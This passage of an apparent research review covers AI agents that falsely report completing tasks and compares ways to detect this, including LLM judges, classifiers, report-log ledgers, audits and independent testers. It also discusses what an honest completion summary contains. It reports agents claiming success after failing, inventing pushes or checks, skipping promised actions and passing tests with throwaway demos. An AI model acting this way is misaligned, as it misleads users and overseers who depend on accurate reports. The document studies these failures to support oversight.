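| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Advani also tried giving the judges a checklist, having them go through the run turn by turn, and removing all of the agent's own messages. No combination scored above 0.65. The specification listed the actions the agent should have taken, so a judge could have compared that list with the tool calls it was shown. Adding the specification to the prompt raised Sonnet's score somewhat, but not above the score Sonnet reached when Advani only deleted the closing message.

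Advani attributes the judges' errors to their treating confident closing language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that ended with an admission of failure 0.27 to 0.36 points more likely to have failed than runs that ended with a claim of completion, whatever the real outcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message helped four of the five judges only slightly and left all five close to guessing.

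The AppWorld result, where the best judge scored 0.54, is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges had to separate 100 runs in which the agent falsely reported success from 100 in which it reported failure. Because all 200 runs had failed, a perfect judge asked whether the agent had completed its task would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

### Counting words instead

The simple classifiers learn from labelled examples which words and word pairs in a run go with false success, giving more weight to the rarer ones. They don't reason about the task. On tau2-bench tasks that weren't in the training examples, the best-known version scored 0.83. A fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

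On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of app calls scored 0.95. It learned, for example, that runs that read a lot of data and changed nothing tended to end in a false "success". But like the judges, it was separating false successes from admitted failures, which an operator can already do by reading the status field. The 0.83 is more useful because it is for telling false successes apart from real ones.

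Some of that 0.83 might come from the labelling method, since "has been" and "successfully" are among the classifier's strongest clues and are also among the phrases that define a false success. Advani checked this by training a version on everything except the closing message. Its score fell only from 0.934 to 0.924, though this was an easier test in which the same tasks could appear in training and testing. So the clues are spread through the run, but they are specific to the setting. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest version's score to between 0.79 and 0.83.

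Advani proposes using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review. If it flags 10% of runs, it catches 72% of false successes, and half of its flags are false alarms. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, a person would review 100 runs, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20 in the other 900.

With the illustrative costs used earlier, a ten-minute review is worth doing only if the work is wrong more than 8% of the time. If 7% of runs are wrong, reviewing all 1,000 is not quite worthwhile. Reviewing the 100 flagged runs clearly is, because half of them are wrong. Only about 2% of the other 900 are wrong, so they aren't worth reviewing.

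Advani also reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, but this isn't a fair comparison with the classifier's 72%. The precision and recall he gives for the judge imply that nearly half of the runs it saw were false successes, compared with about 7% for the classifier. When half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags one run in ten can catch only about a fifth of them. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on this proportion.

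### Newer and better-equipped judges

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier. In the most recent evidence, Cuadron and Gupta had models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 accept or reject finished code without being told who had written it. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Reviewing code against a specification differs from reading a customer-service transcript, but the result gives no sign that stronger models have solved the problem.

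In another recent paper, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) had a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters judge runs from an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark. It called 99% of them failures and scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing. We can learn less from this result because the model is small and most of the failed agents had stopped and handed the customer over without claiming success. A detector that measures how far the agent's internal activations are from those of successful runs did better, scoring 0.787. Its score fell to 0.624 on failures without a tool error, and a company that rents a commercial model usually can't see its activations.

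*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why judges may look better than they are. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the rules, then planted one fault at a time and kept the clean version of each run for comparison. In one fault, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking eligibility, and sends the customer the same reply as in the clean run. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged. Those flags don't show that it detected the faults, because it was reading identical text in the clean versions and flagged them just as often.

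The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises that the agent had added to its reply. It checked the steps but didn't compare the reply with them. Of Mohammadi's faults, an invented promise is the most similar to a false report of completion. His desk also has a short written procedure to check against, which most work lacks.

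### Comparing the report with the log

When an agent reports that it read a file or ran a test, the log shows whether it did. Smyth and colleagues used ordinary code to identify which files the agent had read, so their judge only had to determine what the report claimed.

Some false claims of checking are even easier to detect. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team lists several warning signs, including a final response that says "verified and passing" when the trajectory contains no verification command. A slightly more careful rule would check whether the last edit came after the last test. It would catch all 15 cases (6.0%) in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* in which agents changed their program after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked.

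*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) extends the idea to a whole report. Its system runs beside a coding agent, records the agent's messages, tool calls and results, and builds a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. A reviewer can follow the links from a sentence in the report back to the original records. In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to a Python library and its tests passed. The agent then looked at how similar functions treat missing data, added a safeguard, wrote another test and ran the tests again. Its closing message mentioned one passing run, and the graph showed which behaviour each run had covered.

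Kim and colleagues don't measure how many false claims their system exposes or whether it saves reviewers time. The records are exact copies, but a language model groups them and decides which ones support a claim, and it can make mistakes in both. Kim and colleagues therefore present the graph as an aid for a human reviewer, who can always open the underlying records.

*Assay* (2026) describes a stricter version that can block a change. This version keeps a signed list of claims and their evidence, and treats a claim as stale when its evidence no longer matches the code. A project's automatic build fails if the evidence for any affected part is stale or unreviewed. In a supervised setup, the agent never holds the signing key, so it can't add an entry by itself.

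A ledger would not flag the report about the orders page, since the agent did add the code and the six tests did pass after the last edit. It could still help the developer, who could follow the link from "added pagination" to code that loads more orders on scrolling. A ledger also can't make up for a log that is accurate but doesn't show whether the task was done. The agent that pushed its changes to the wrong repository had a log entry for every step it reported, and only checking the pull request would have shown that it hadn't changed.

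### Auditing the procedure

A benchmark that looks only at the final state can also be too generous. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs that the customer-service benchmark had scored as successes, which makes their study the mirror image of Advani's. They compared four pairs of things:

- what the agent did, and what company policy allows
- what the agent told the customer about the policy, and what the policy says
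- what the agent said it had done, and its tool calls
- the data the agent reported, and the data its tools had returned

The checks also covered whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model, broke at least one of the six rules. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when only runs that broke no rules counted. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers who had confirmed an action that it would carry it out, then did not make the tool call.

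The judge in this study was a language model, GPT-5, and it seems to have done well. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 successes it flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of the flags. This is consistent with Advani's result, because the judge in this study had narrower questions to answer and was given the policy and the correct solution. The review covered only the violations the judge reported, so the number it missed is unknown.

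The audit comes closer than a ledger to testing the goal claim. By its measure, Mistral-Large-3 ignored or misread the customer's wishes in 26% of airline runs, and GPT-5 did so in 3%. But the judge could tell because the benchmark states what each customer wants. Without such a statement, an audit would find that the agent on the orders page had followed the developer's instruction, run its tests and accurately reported doing both.

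### Looking at the outcome

Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested whether a better judge can make up for not seeing the outcome. An agent repeatedly changed a product to improve its results with simulated users, whose reactions the agent could not see. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. Park and Choi then added a judge that read the whole product, each change and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes the judge accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

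On a second task, where inspecting the product was enough to determine whether it met the goal, the same judge accepted no false improvements. Park and Choi conclude that the information available to a judge matters more than the judge's quality. Their draft describes a small pilot with simulated users, so the percentages are rough, but judge quality can't easily explain the difference between the tasks, since both used the same judge.

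When the agent learned only whether each change had passed the outcome check, it did about as well as when it also saw the numbers (an average result of 110 against 113). Cuadron and Gupta's agents also benefited from being told only that verification had failed.

### Tests by another author

Tests are the usual way to check outcomes in software, but the agent's own tests are a poor check. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent had either not tested what the user would actually do or tested a stand-in for it in 75.3% of failed runs. For example, one custom test could pass on an internal routine while the live service kept its old behaviour.

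In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small services to test whether a separate agent writes better tests than the builder. The second agent, working from the specification in a fresh conversation, wrote tests that caught significantly more faults than the builder's own. Using a model from a different company as the second agent did not improve the results further. In rare cases, the second agent wrote a test that correct code would fail, which Sion and April call a false oracle.

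They recommend that the tester write its first tests before it sees the code, and that the builder receive only examples of what went wrong, never the tests themselves. Withholding the tests addresses the problem in *Building to the Test*, where agents that could run the official tests passed them with a throwaway demo.

The study doesn't show that a separate tester catches misread requests, because the builder understood the specifications and wrote correct programs, but its tests were incomplete. Incomplete tests are easier to catch than a misread request, since a second reader with the same understanding can still think of a case that the first one forgot.

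The checks differ in which claims they can test:

| Check | Action claim | Check claim | Goal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | Flags runs that resemble earlier false successes | No | Only if the earlier examples include misread goals |
| Comparison of report and log | Yes | Yes, if it records the order of edits and tests | No, but it can lead a reviewer to what the agent built |
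| Procedure audit | Yes | Yes, where the procedure requires the check | Only with a record of what the user wanted |
| Measurement of the outcome | Yes, where the action leaves a trace | No | Only if it measures what the user wanted |
| Tests by a separate agent | Partly, by testing the product | No, but it provides fresh evidence | Only where the written request settles the meaning |

### When the checker shares the misreading

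A misread request is harder to catch because the builder's tests are based on the same misreading and so confirm it, as on the orders page. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of a material and used that interpretation in both its program and its tests' expected results. The program passed its own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

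A second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the builder's interpretation of the task, which it can get from the code, the plan, the tests or even names alone. Sion and April let the tester see the program's public interface before it writes its tests. If that interface includes a function called "loadMoreOrders", the tester has a strong hint that pagination means scrolling.

Even a tester with no such hints may read the task the same way. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), different agents independently wrote the same program in several languages. Groups of these programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and the failures were concentrated in certain parts of the specification. Sion and April cite a much older experiment by Knight and Leveson that found the same kind of overlap in the failures of independently developed versions of a program.

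A tester that does read the request differently from the agent still can't tell which reading the developer intended. Suppose, as before, that the developer is 70% likely to want infinite scroll and 30% likely to want page buttons, and that the agent has built infinite scroll. Suppose also that a fresh tester has a 30% chance of taking "pagination" to mean buttons. The tester will then object 30% of the time whatever the developer wanted, because the developer's unstated wish doesn't affect how the tester reads the word. By Bayes' rule, an objection leaves the odds at 7 to 3 in favour of infinite scroll.

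The objection shows that the request has two plausible readings. Most requests probably don't, and a builder and a tester who both read "add Next and Previous buttons" would seldom disagree about it. Disagreement can therefore pick out the few requests worth asking the developer about. Sion and April found that their separate tester exposed ambiguities in the specifications, and they propose listing such ambiguities as open questions for a person to settle before the builder starts, though they didn't test this. They also say that checking against a written specification can't close the gap between the specification and what the user needs, which they leave to human approval and to what happens when people use the software.

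## What an honest completion summary has to contain

### What a user can learn from "done"

A person approving an agent's work usually starts with its closing message, which may be only "Done". The more often the agent also writes that after getting the task wrong, the less the person can learn from it.

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right. If it writes "done" after every task, reading that message doesn't change the chance that the work is right, which stays at 80%. If it admits a problem in 15 of the 20 failures and writes "done" after the other 85 tasks, 80 of those 85 messages are true, or about 94%.

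In general, if a share w of the work is wrong and the agent writes "done" after a share f of its failures, the chance that work reported as done is right is

(1 − w) / [(1 − w) + wf].

With w at 0.2, this is 0.8/1.0 when f is 1 and 0.8/0.85 when f is 0.25. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds start at 4 to 1, and the word "done" multiplies them by 1/f, so they become 16 to 1 when f is 0.25.

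In Advani's customer-service runs, f ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If both models got 20% of their tasks wrong, a claim of success would raise the chance that the work is right from 80% to 97% for GPT-5.2, but only to 84% for Qwen. With the illustrative costs used earlier, users could therefore skip a ten-minute review when GPT-5.2 reported success, but not when Qwen did.

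This calculation treats all failures alike, but an agent can't admit a misreading it doesn't know about. Suppose that of 400 tasks, the agent gets 320 right, makes a mistake in carrying out 60 and misreads the request in 20. It admits 45 of the 60 mistakes and none of the misreadings. It therefore reports 355 tasks as done, of which 320, or 90%, are right. Misreadings caused a quarter of all the failures but account for 20 of the 35 that the agent reports as done. As an agent admits more of the mistakes it can see, misreadings make up a larger share of the failures it doesn't report.

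A one-word summary also forces the user to accept or doubt everything at once. Of 435 reports that Yang and colleagues sampled from real coding sessions, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Many of those reports may also have described useful work accurately. When users challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was unfaithful, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. A summary made of separate, specific claims lets the user accept the sound ones and challenge the rest.

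### The reading of the request

The agent on the orders page reported that it had added pagination. It could have written the same sentence if it had built numbered buttons, so the developer couldn't tell from it which feature they had received. A useful statement of how the agent interpreted the request would be false if the agent had built the other feature. "Orders load 20 at a time as you scroll" meets this requirement, but a sentence that only repeats the user's own word usually doesn't.

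An agent can write such a sentence without suspecting a misreading, because it only has to describe what a person using the page will see. The developer can then compare that description with what they had in mind. This works well for the orders page because the difference between scrolling and clicking takes only a few words to describe.

A plain description works less well for a sales total that wrongly includes cancelled orders. An agent that never thought about cancelled orders might write that the page "adds up every order placed in the month". That is accurate, but a manager would spot the error only by noticing the word "every" and wondering about cancellations. An agent that had considered the question would have added "including cancelled ones". A plain description is therefore weakest when the agent misreads the task by overlooking something, because it has no reason to mention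 what it overlooked.

The description also has to match what the agent built. In the case from Yang and colleagues, the agent reported infinite scroll but had built a "Load more" button. A user who wanted infinite scroll would have approved the agent's stated interpretation and received the button instead. Agents should therefore write the description from the finished code, not from their plan, especially since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports lean toward the plan when the work has departed from it.

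In the example with 400 tasks, suppose that a concrete description lets users catch half of the 20 misreadings. Of the "done" messages that they still accept, 320 out of 345 are then true, or 93%. If users caught every misreading, the figure would be nearly 96%. The gain is modest because misreadings were only 5% of the tasks. It would be larger for an agent that works mostly from loose one-line requests.

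### The choices the request left open

Even an agent that understands the kind of thing the user wants has to fill in details. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed how easily people overlook these details. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows the user a running record of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

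In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of two adults and two young children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

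The request was also ambiguous in ways that more care couldn't have resolved. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different remedies, such as using the average or the highest price. For the aquarium, Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed. It consistently assumed the opposite for the Seattle Children's Museum. The museum's website lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's requires ticking a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have followed the easiest route through each website. A user couldn't have predicted this or discovered it from the total price.

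An honest summary of the aquarium task would state the estimated youth price, the day the agent took its prices from, and its assumption about residency. It wouldn't need to list every link the agent clicked. A reasonable rule is to include a choice if a different one would change the user's result and the user is more likely than the agent to know which is right. The case for including the estimated price is stronger because the agent presented a guess as a published price.

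### What the agent checked, and against whose standard

"All six tests pass" is true of the orders page, but the developer also needs to know who wrote the tests, because the conclusions they can draw from the result depend on it.

| Where the standard came from | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Tests the agent wrote for this task | The code does what the agent meant it to do, in the cases tested |
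| Tests that were already in the project | The change hasn't broken the older behaviour that those tests cover |
| Criteria the user wrote down | The work meets those criteria, as far as the checks cover them |
| The user's own look at the result | The work is what the user wanted, where the difference is visible |

Yang and colleagues add that evidence has to match a claim's object, conditions and state. Suppose an agent tests the orders page with 45 orders on the developer's laptop, then changes the code and reports that the live page works for all customers. The test covered a different copy of the page (the object), a smaller set of orders (the conditions) and an earlier version of the code (the state). In the case of the missing database tables, the agent said its change would ensure that the tables existed. Its evidence supported a narrower report: "I added calls to the routine that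 creates the tables, but I haven't confirmed that the tables now exist."

A summary has to do more than name a check. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 37 real software issues in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risks. They turned facts from each agent's full record into 4,799 questions. A language model answered 92.7% of them correctly when given the record and 52.0% when given only the agent's reports.

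In one of these tasks, an agent wrote two test scripts for a change to how Django, a framework for building websites, opens a database shell. One script captured the settings that the program passed on, and the other ran the whole process with and without a password. The report mentioned a test but didn't describe either script, and the model couldn't answer a question about them in any of three attempts. Two human annotators found that this kind of gap was the most common, making up 55.4% of the missing information by one's count and 59.2% by the other's.

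Xu and colleagues then added another mention of each fact that the reports had covered too vaguely, which made no detectable difference. Adding the supporting evidence instead raised the model's score by 19 points. The researchers used the correct answers to guide their choice of evidence, so an agent writing its own report would probably gain less. Writing "I tested the password case" seems nearly useless, while writing "I opened the shell once with an empty password and once with a real one" lets a reader see what the test could have caught.

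These questions covered everything in the record, most of which a supervisor doesn't need. But the gap was 36.1 points even on the questions that two language models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. No people took the test, so the study shows only what information the reports contain. A busy reader would presumably take in less.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim that something works to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if no such action exists. One agent in their data reported "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local" although its log contained no push. A ledger like the one Kim and colleagues built could supply these links, so the summary could stay short.

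### What the agent did not do

Agents rarely report what they left undone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 5.3% of the 20,641 claims in agents' reports were statements that the agent had not done something. The share of admitted gaps is probably even lower, because the 5.3% includes reassurances such as "I did not modify the config".

Problems also go missing from agents' reports as the work goes on. In the study by Xu and colleagues, an average of 22.3 facts per task were missing from the reports by the last stage, and 18.9 of them dated from earlier stages. One agent working on Django discovered that its change could cause a server error on websites with certain customised user accounts. Someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get the error instead of a normal logout. The agent's reports never explained when this would happen. A closing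 summary should list every unresolved problem, including any the agent found early on and then worked around.

"Not done" can mean that the agent didn't try, that it tried and failed, or that it looked for information and found none, and each calls for a different response. In the aquarium task, a user who read "I couldn't find a youth price" would ask the ticket office, while one who read "I didn't look for one" would go back to the agent. Participants in the second Microsoft study asked for this distinction. One preferred a summary that showed what the agent couldn't find, because the other formats expressed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

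OpenAI's confessions would put admissions like these in a separate message, but a user can act on them only if they appear in the message the user reads.

### Where the user should look first

In the experiment with planted defects, most of the failed reviews never tested the requirement that the code broke, so telling people where to look might help more than asking them to look harder. But agents are poor judges of where their work is weak, so having them point to the part they're least sure of may not help. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates barely separated good work from bad. A bad pointer could also draw attention away from the real error. Participants in the Microsoft studies already tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

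Even an agent that judges its own work poorly can help the user catch a misread request by pointing them to where the request's main word shows up in the result. For "add pagination", that is the bottom of the orders page. For "monthly sales", it is one month's total and the list of orders that went into it. Only the user can compare these with what they wanted, so checking them is a better use of their minute than rerunning tests the agent has already run.

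### Whether people catch more errors with a better summary

The second and third Microsoft studies tested summaries that contain some of these items. In the second, participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The researchers replaced the long record of steps with one of three short formats, though participants could still open the full record. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and the agent's assumptions.

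| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, and each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still reach a wrong total. The flowchart, which shows little except the process, had the worst results.

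For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the screenshots or text behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

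When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). Over all tasks, the new interface saved only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The detailed figures imply that this gain came from rejecting fewer right answers, since participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

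People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence in it at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, instead of 3.6 (g = 0.85). With so few participants, all of these effects are uncertain. The confidence interval for the speed-up includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence starts at 0.01. But a summary that makes people more confident in their wrong answers without reducing their errors would be worse than a plain one, because they would have less reason to check again later.

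One likely cause is the green tick beside each requirement. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a tick. Like a report of "done", a tick gives the agent's conclusion without the evidence for it. The agent would do better to write what it found ("the site lists $30 for adults on Saturday") and let the user decide whether this meets the requirement.

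The study probably underestimates the value of stating assumptions when a request has been misread, for two reasons. Participants were checking answers to other people's questions, so they couldn't compare the assumptions with what they themselves wanted. Several said the assumptions would be more useful in their daily work. The researchers also scored each judgement against a fixed answer, and three participants disagreed with assumptions that the fixed answer may have shared.

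The study is also too optimistic because people wrote the lists of assumptions and could include choices that the agent had made without noticing, such as leaving guests out of the cost of a museum membership. An agent writing its own list would have to find these choices itself.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a separate study of AI-assisted writing, was also inconclusive. It showed some participants the assumptions behind an AI's plan and asked them to find errors in the plan and the resulting draft. Those participants had the highest accuracy in the raw figures, but after adjustment for differences between participants, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people who had no such aid. Stating assumptions is worth doing because it gives users something to compare with what they wanted, but the evidence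 that they will make the comparison is weak.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the work

An agent could also report how likely it thinks it is to have succeeded. Even if that estimate weren't overconfident, a single number wouldn't show the user what to do. The 67% worked out earlier for the orders page combines a 70% chance that the agent read the request correctly with a 95% chance that its code works. An agent with those two chances reversed would report the same 67%. The first agent's user should answer one question about buttons, which would settle what the request meant and leave only the 5% risk of faulty code. The second agent's user should test the code, since confirming what the request meant would raise the chance of success only from 67% to 70%.

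Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report the two kinds of doubt separately. At each step, the agent rated its confidence in its next action. It also rated how much the request left open, from 0 (only one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing). If the second rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user for clarification. Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household chores after removing details from half of the requests. For instance, a request to put a mug in a particular place became "put a mug somewhere".

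Agents that rated the two doubts separately were better at asking questions when they should, but the improvement varied by model and task. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household requests, up from 26% when it gave only one rating, and 94% of its questions were about requests that really were incomplete. In the shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and 27% of its questions were about incomplete requests. Half of the requests were incomplete, so questions asked at random would have been justified more often. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete shopping requests, and 69% of its questions were justified.

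Averaged over all models and tests, agents completed fewer tasks when they gave both ratings (27.0%) than when they gave one (28.6%). Matsnev suggests that agents used part of their limited reasoning to debate whether the request was clear. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked questions about 93% of the incomplete household requests, but it also asked about many complete ones, and its success rate there fell from 54% to 23%.

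These results give some support for stating the two doubts in separate sentences of the summary. They also show that an agent can't yet reliably tell which requests have more than one reading, so a user shouldn't assume that a request had only one just because the summary states no doubt.

### What hedging and length cost

An agent that attaches a warning to every report gives the user no more information than one that always reports "done". Suppose again that an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong and attaches a warning to 15 of those. If it also warns about 8 of the 80 correct tasks, the user can find the 15 errors by reviewing 23 reports. If it warns about 24 correct tasks, finding the same 15 errors takes 39 reviews. If it warns about every task, the user has to review all 100.

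Current models seem to hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which reviews earlier research on how models express uncertainty, describes a tendency to put decisiveness first. In one study it covers, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If agents do the same, their reports would contain the fewest useful warnings when the stakes are highest.

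People seem to react to stated uncertainty, though not always to their benefit. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants an AI's answers to reasoning puzzles with either an explanation or the probability that the answer was correct. When the AI was wrong, 37.5% of those who saw a probability reached the right answer, compared with 16.2% of those who saw an explanation. But when the AI was right, those who saw a probability agreed with it less often (75.8% against 84.2%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

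If the true effects were that size, whether showing the probability helps would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among 100 answers of which 20 were wrong, people would correct about 4 more errors but reject about 7 more good answers. On a puzzle, where each mistake counts the same, they would do worse. With agents' work, rejecting a good result might mean 15 minutes of redoing it, while accepting a bad one might mean losing several hours later, so the added doubt would probably save time overall.

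Longer summaries also take longer to read. By the formula used for reviews, if the agent is wrong in 20% of tasks, two more minutes of reading are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of catching an error by at least 4 percentage points. If it's wrong in 5%, they must raise it by about 18 points. An agent that makes fewer errors should therefore write shorter summaries.

A report can be improved without making it longer. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same total length, the share of questions readers could answer rose by about 8 points. That closes only a small part of the 40.7-point gap. Giving readers everything that had appeared on the terminal, nearly four times as much text, still left a gap of 19 points. No summary of reasonable length can contain the whole record, so the agent should favour the facts that would change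 what the user does next.

### The pagination report, rewritten

The agent's original message amounted to this:

> I added pagination to the orders page. Orders now load in batches of 20, and all six tests pass.

Suppose that the agent had not opened the page in a browser and that the shop also has a list of archived orders, which it left alone. An honest summary could read:

> The orders page now shows 20 orders and loads 20 more each time someone scrolls to the bottom. It has no page numbers or Next and Previous buttons. I took "pagination" to mean loading in batches, and I chose 20 because the request didn't give a number. I wrote six tests of the scrolling, and all of them passed after my last edit, but they don't check whether you wanted scrolling. I haven't opened the page in a browser, and the archived orders still load all at once. It would help if you looked at the bottom of the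 orders page first, and if you expected buttons there, I'll replace the scrolling.

This summary is about 110 words instead of 19, which adds less than half a minute of reading. With the illustrative costs, the extra reading is worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching an error by even one percentage point. The summary also replaces the original's one misleading phrase, "added pagination", with a description of the page.

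An agent that never thought of page buttons couldn't write the whole summary, because it would have no reason to mention missing buttons, explain how it had read the word, or offer a replacement. It could still write the first sentence, give the details of the tests, list the two things it left undone, and ask the developer to look at the bottom of the page. A developer who wanted buttons could still find the mistake in the first sentence.

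An agent that could write the full summary had recognised both readings of the request, so it could also have asked "scrolling or page buttons?" before it started, or checked which one the shop's customer list already used. If the developer had gone to lunch, it could reasonably have built the likelier reading and explained its choice at the end. A developer who wanted buttons would then lose time replacing the scrolling, but wouldn't have to ask how to get to the next page.
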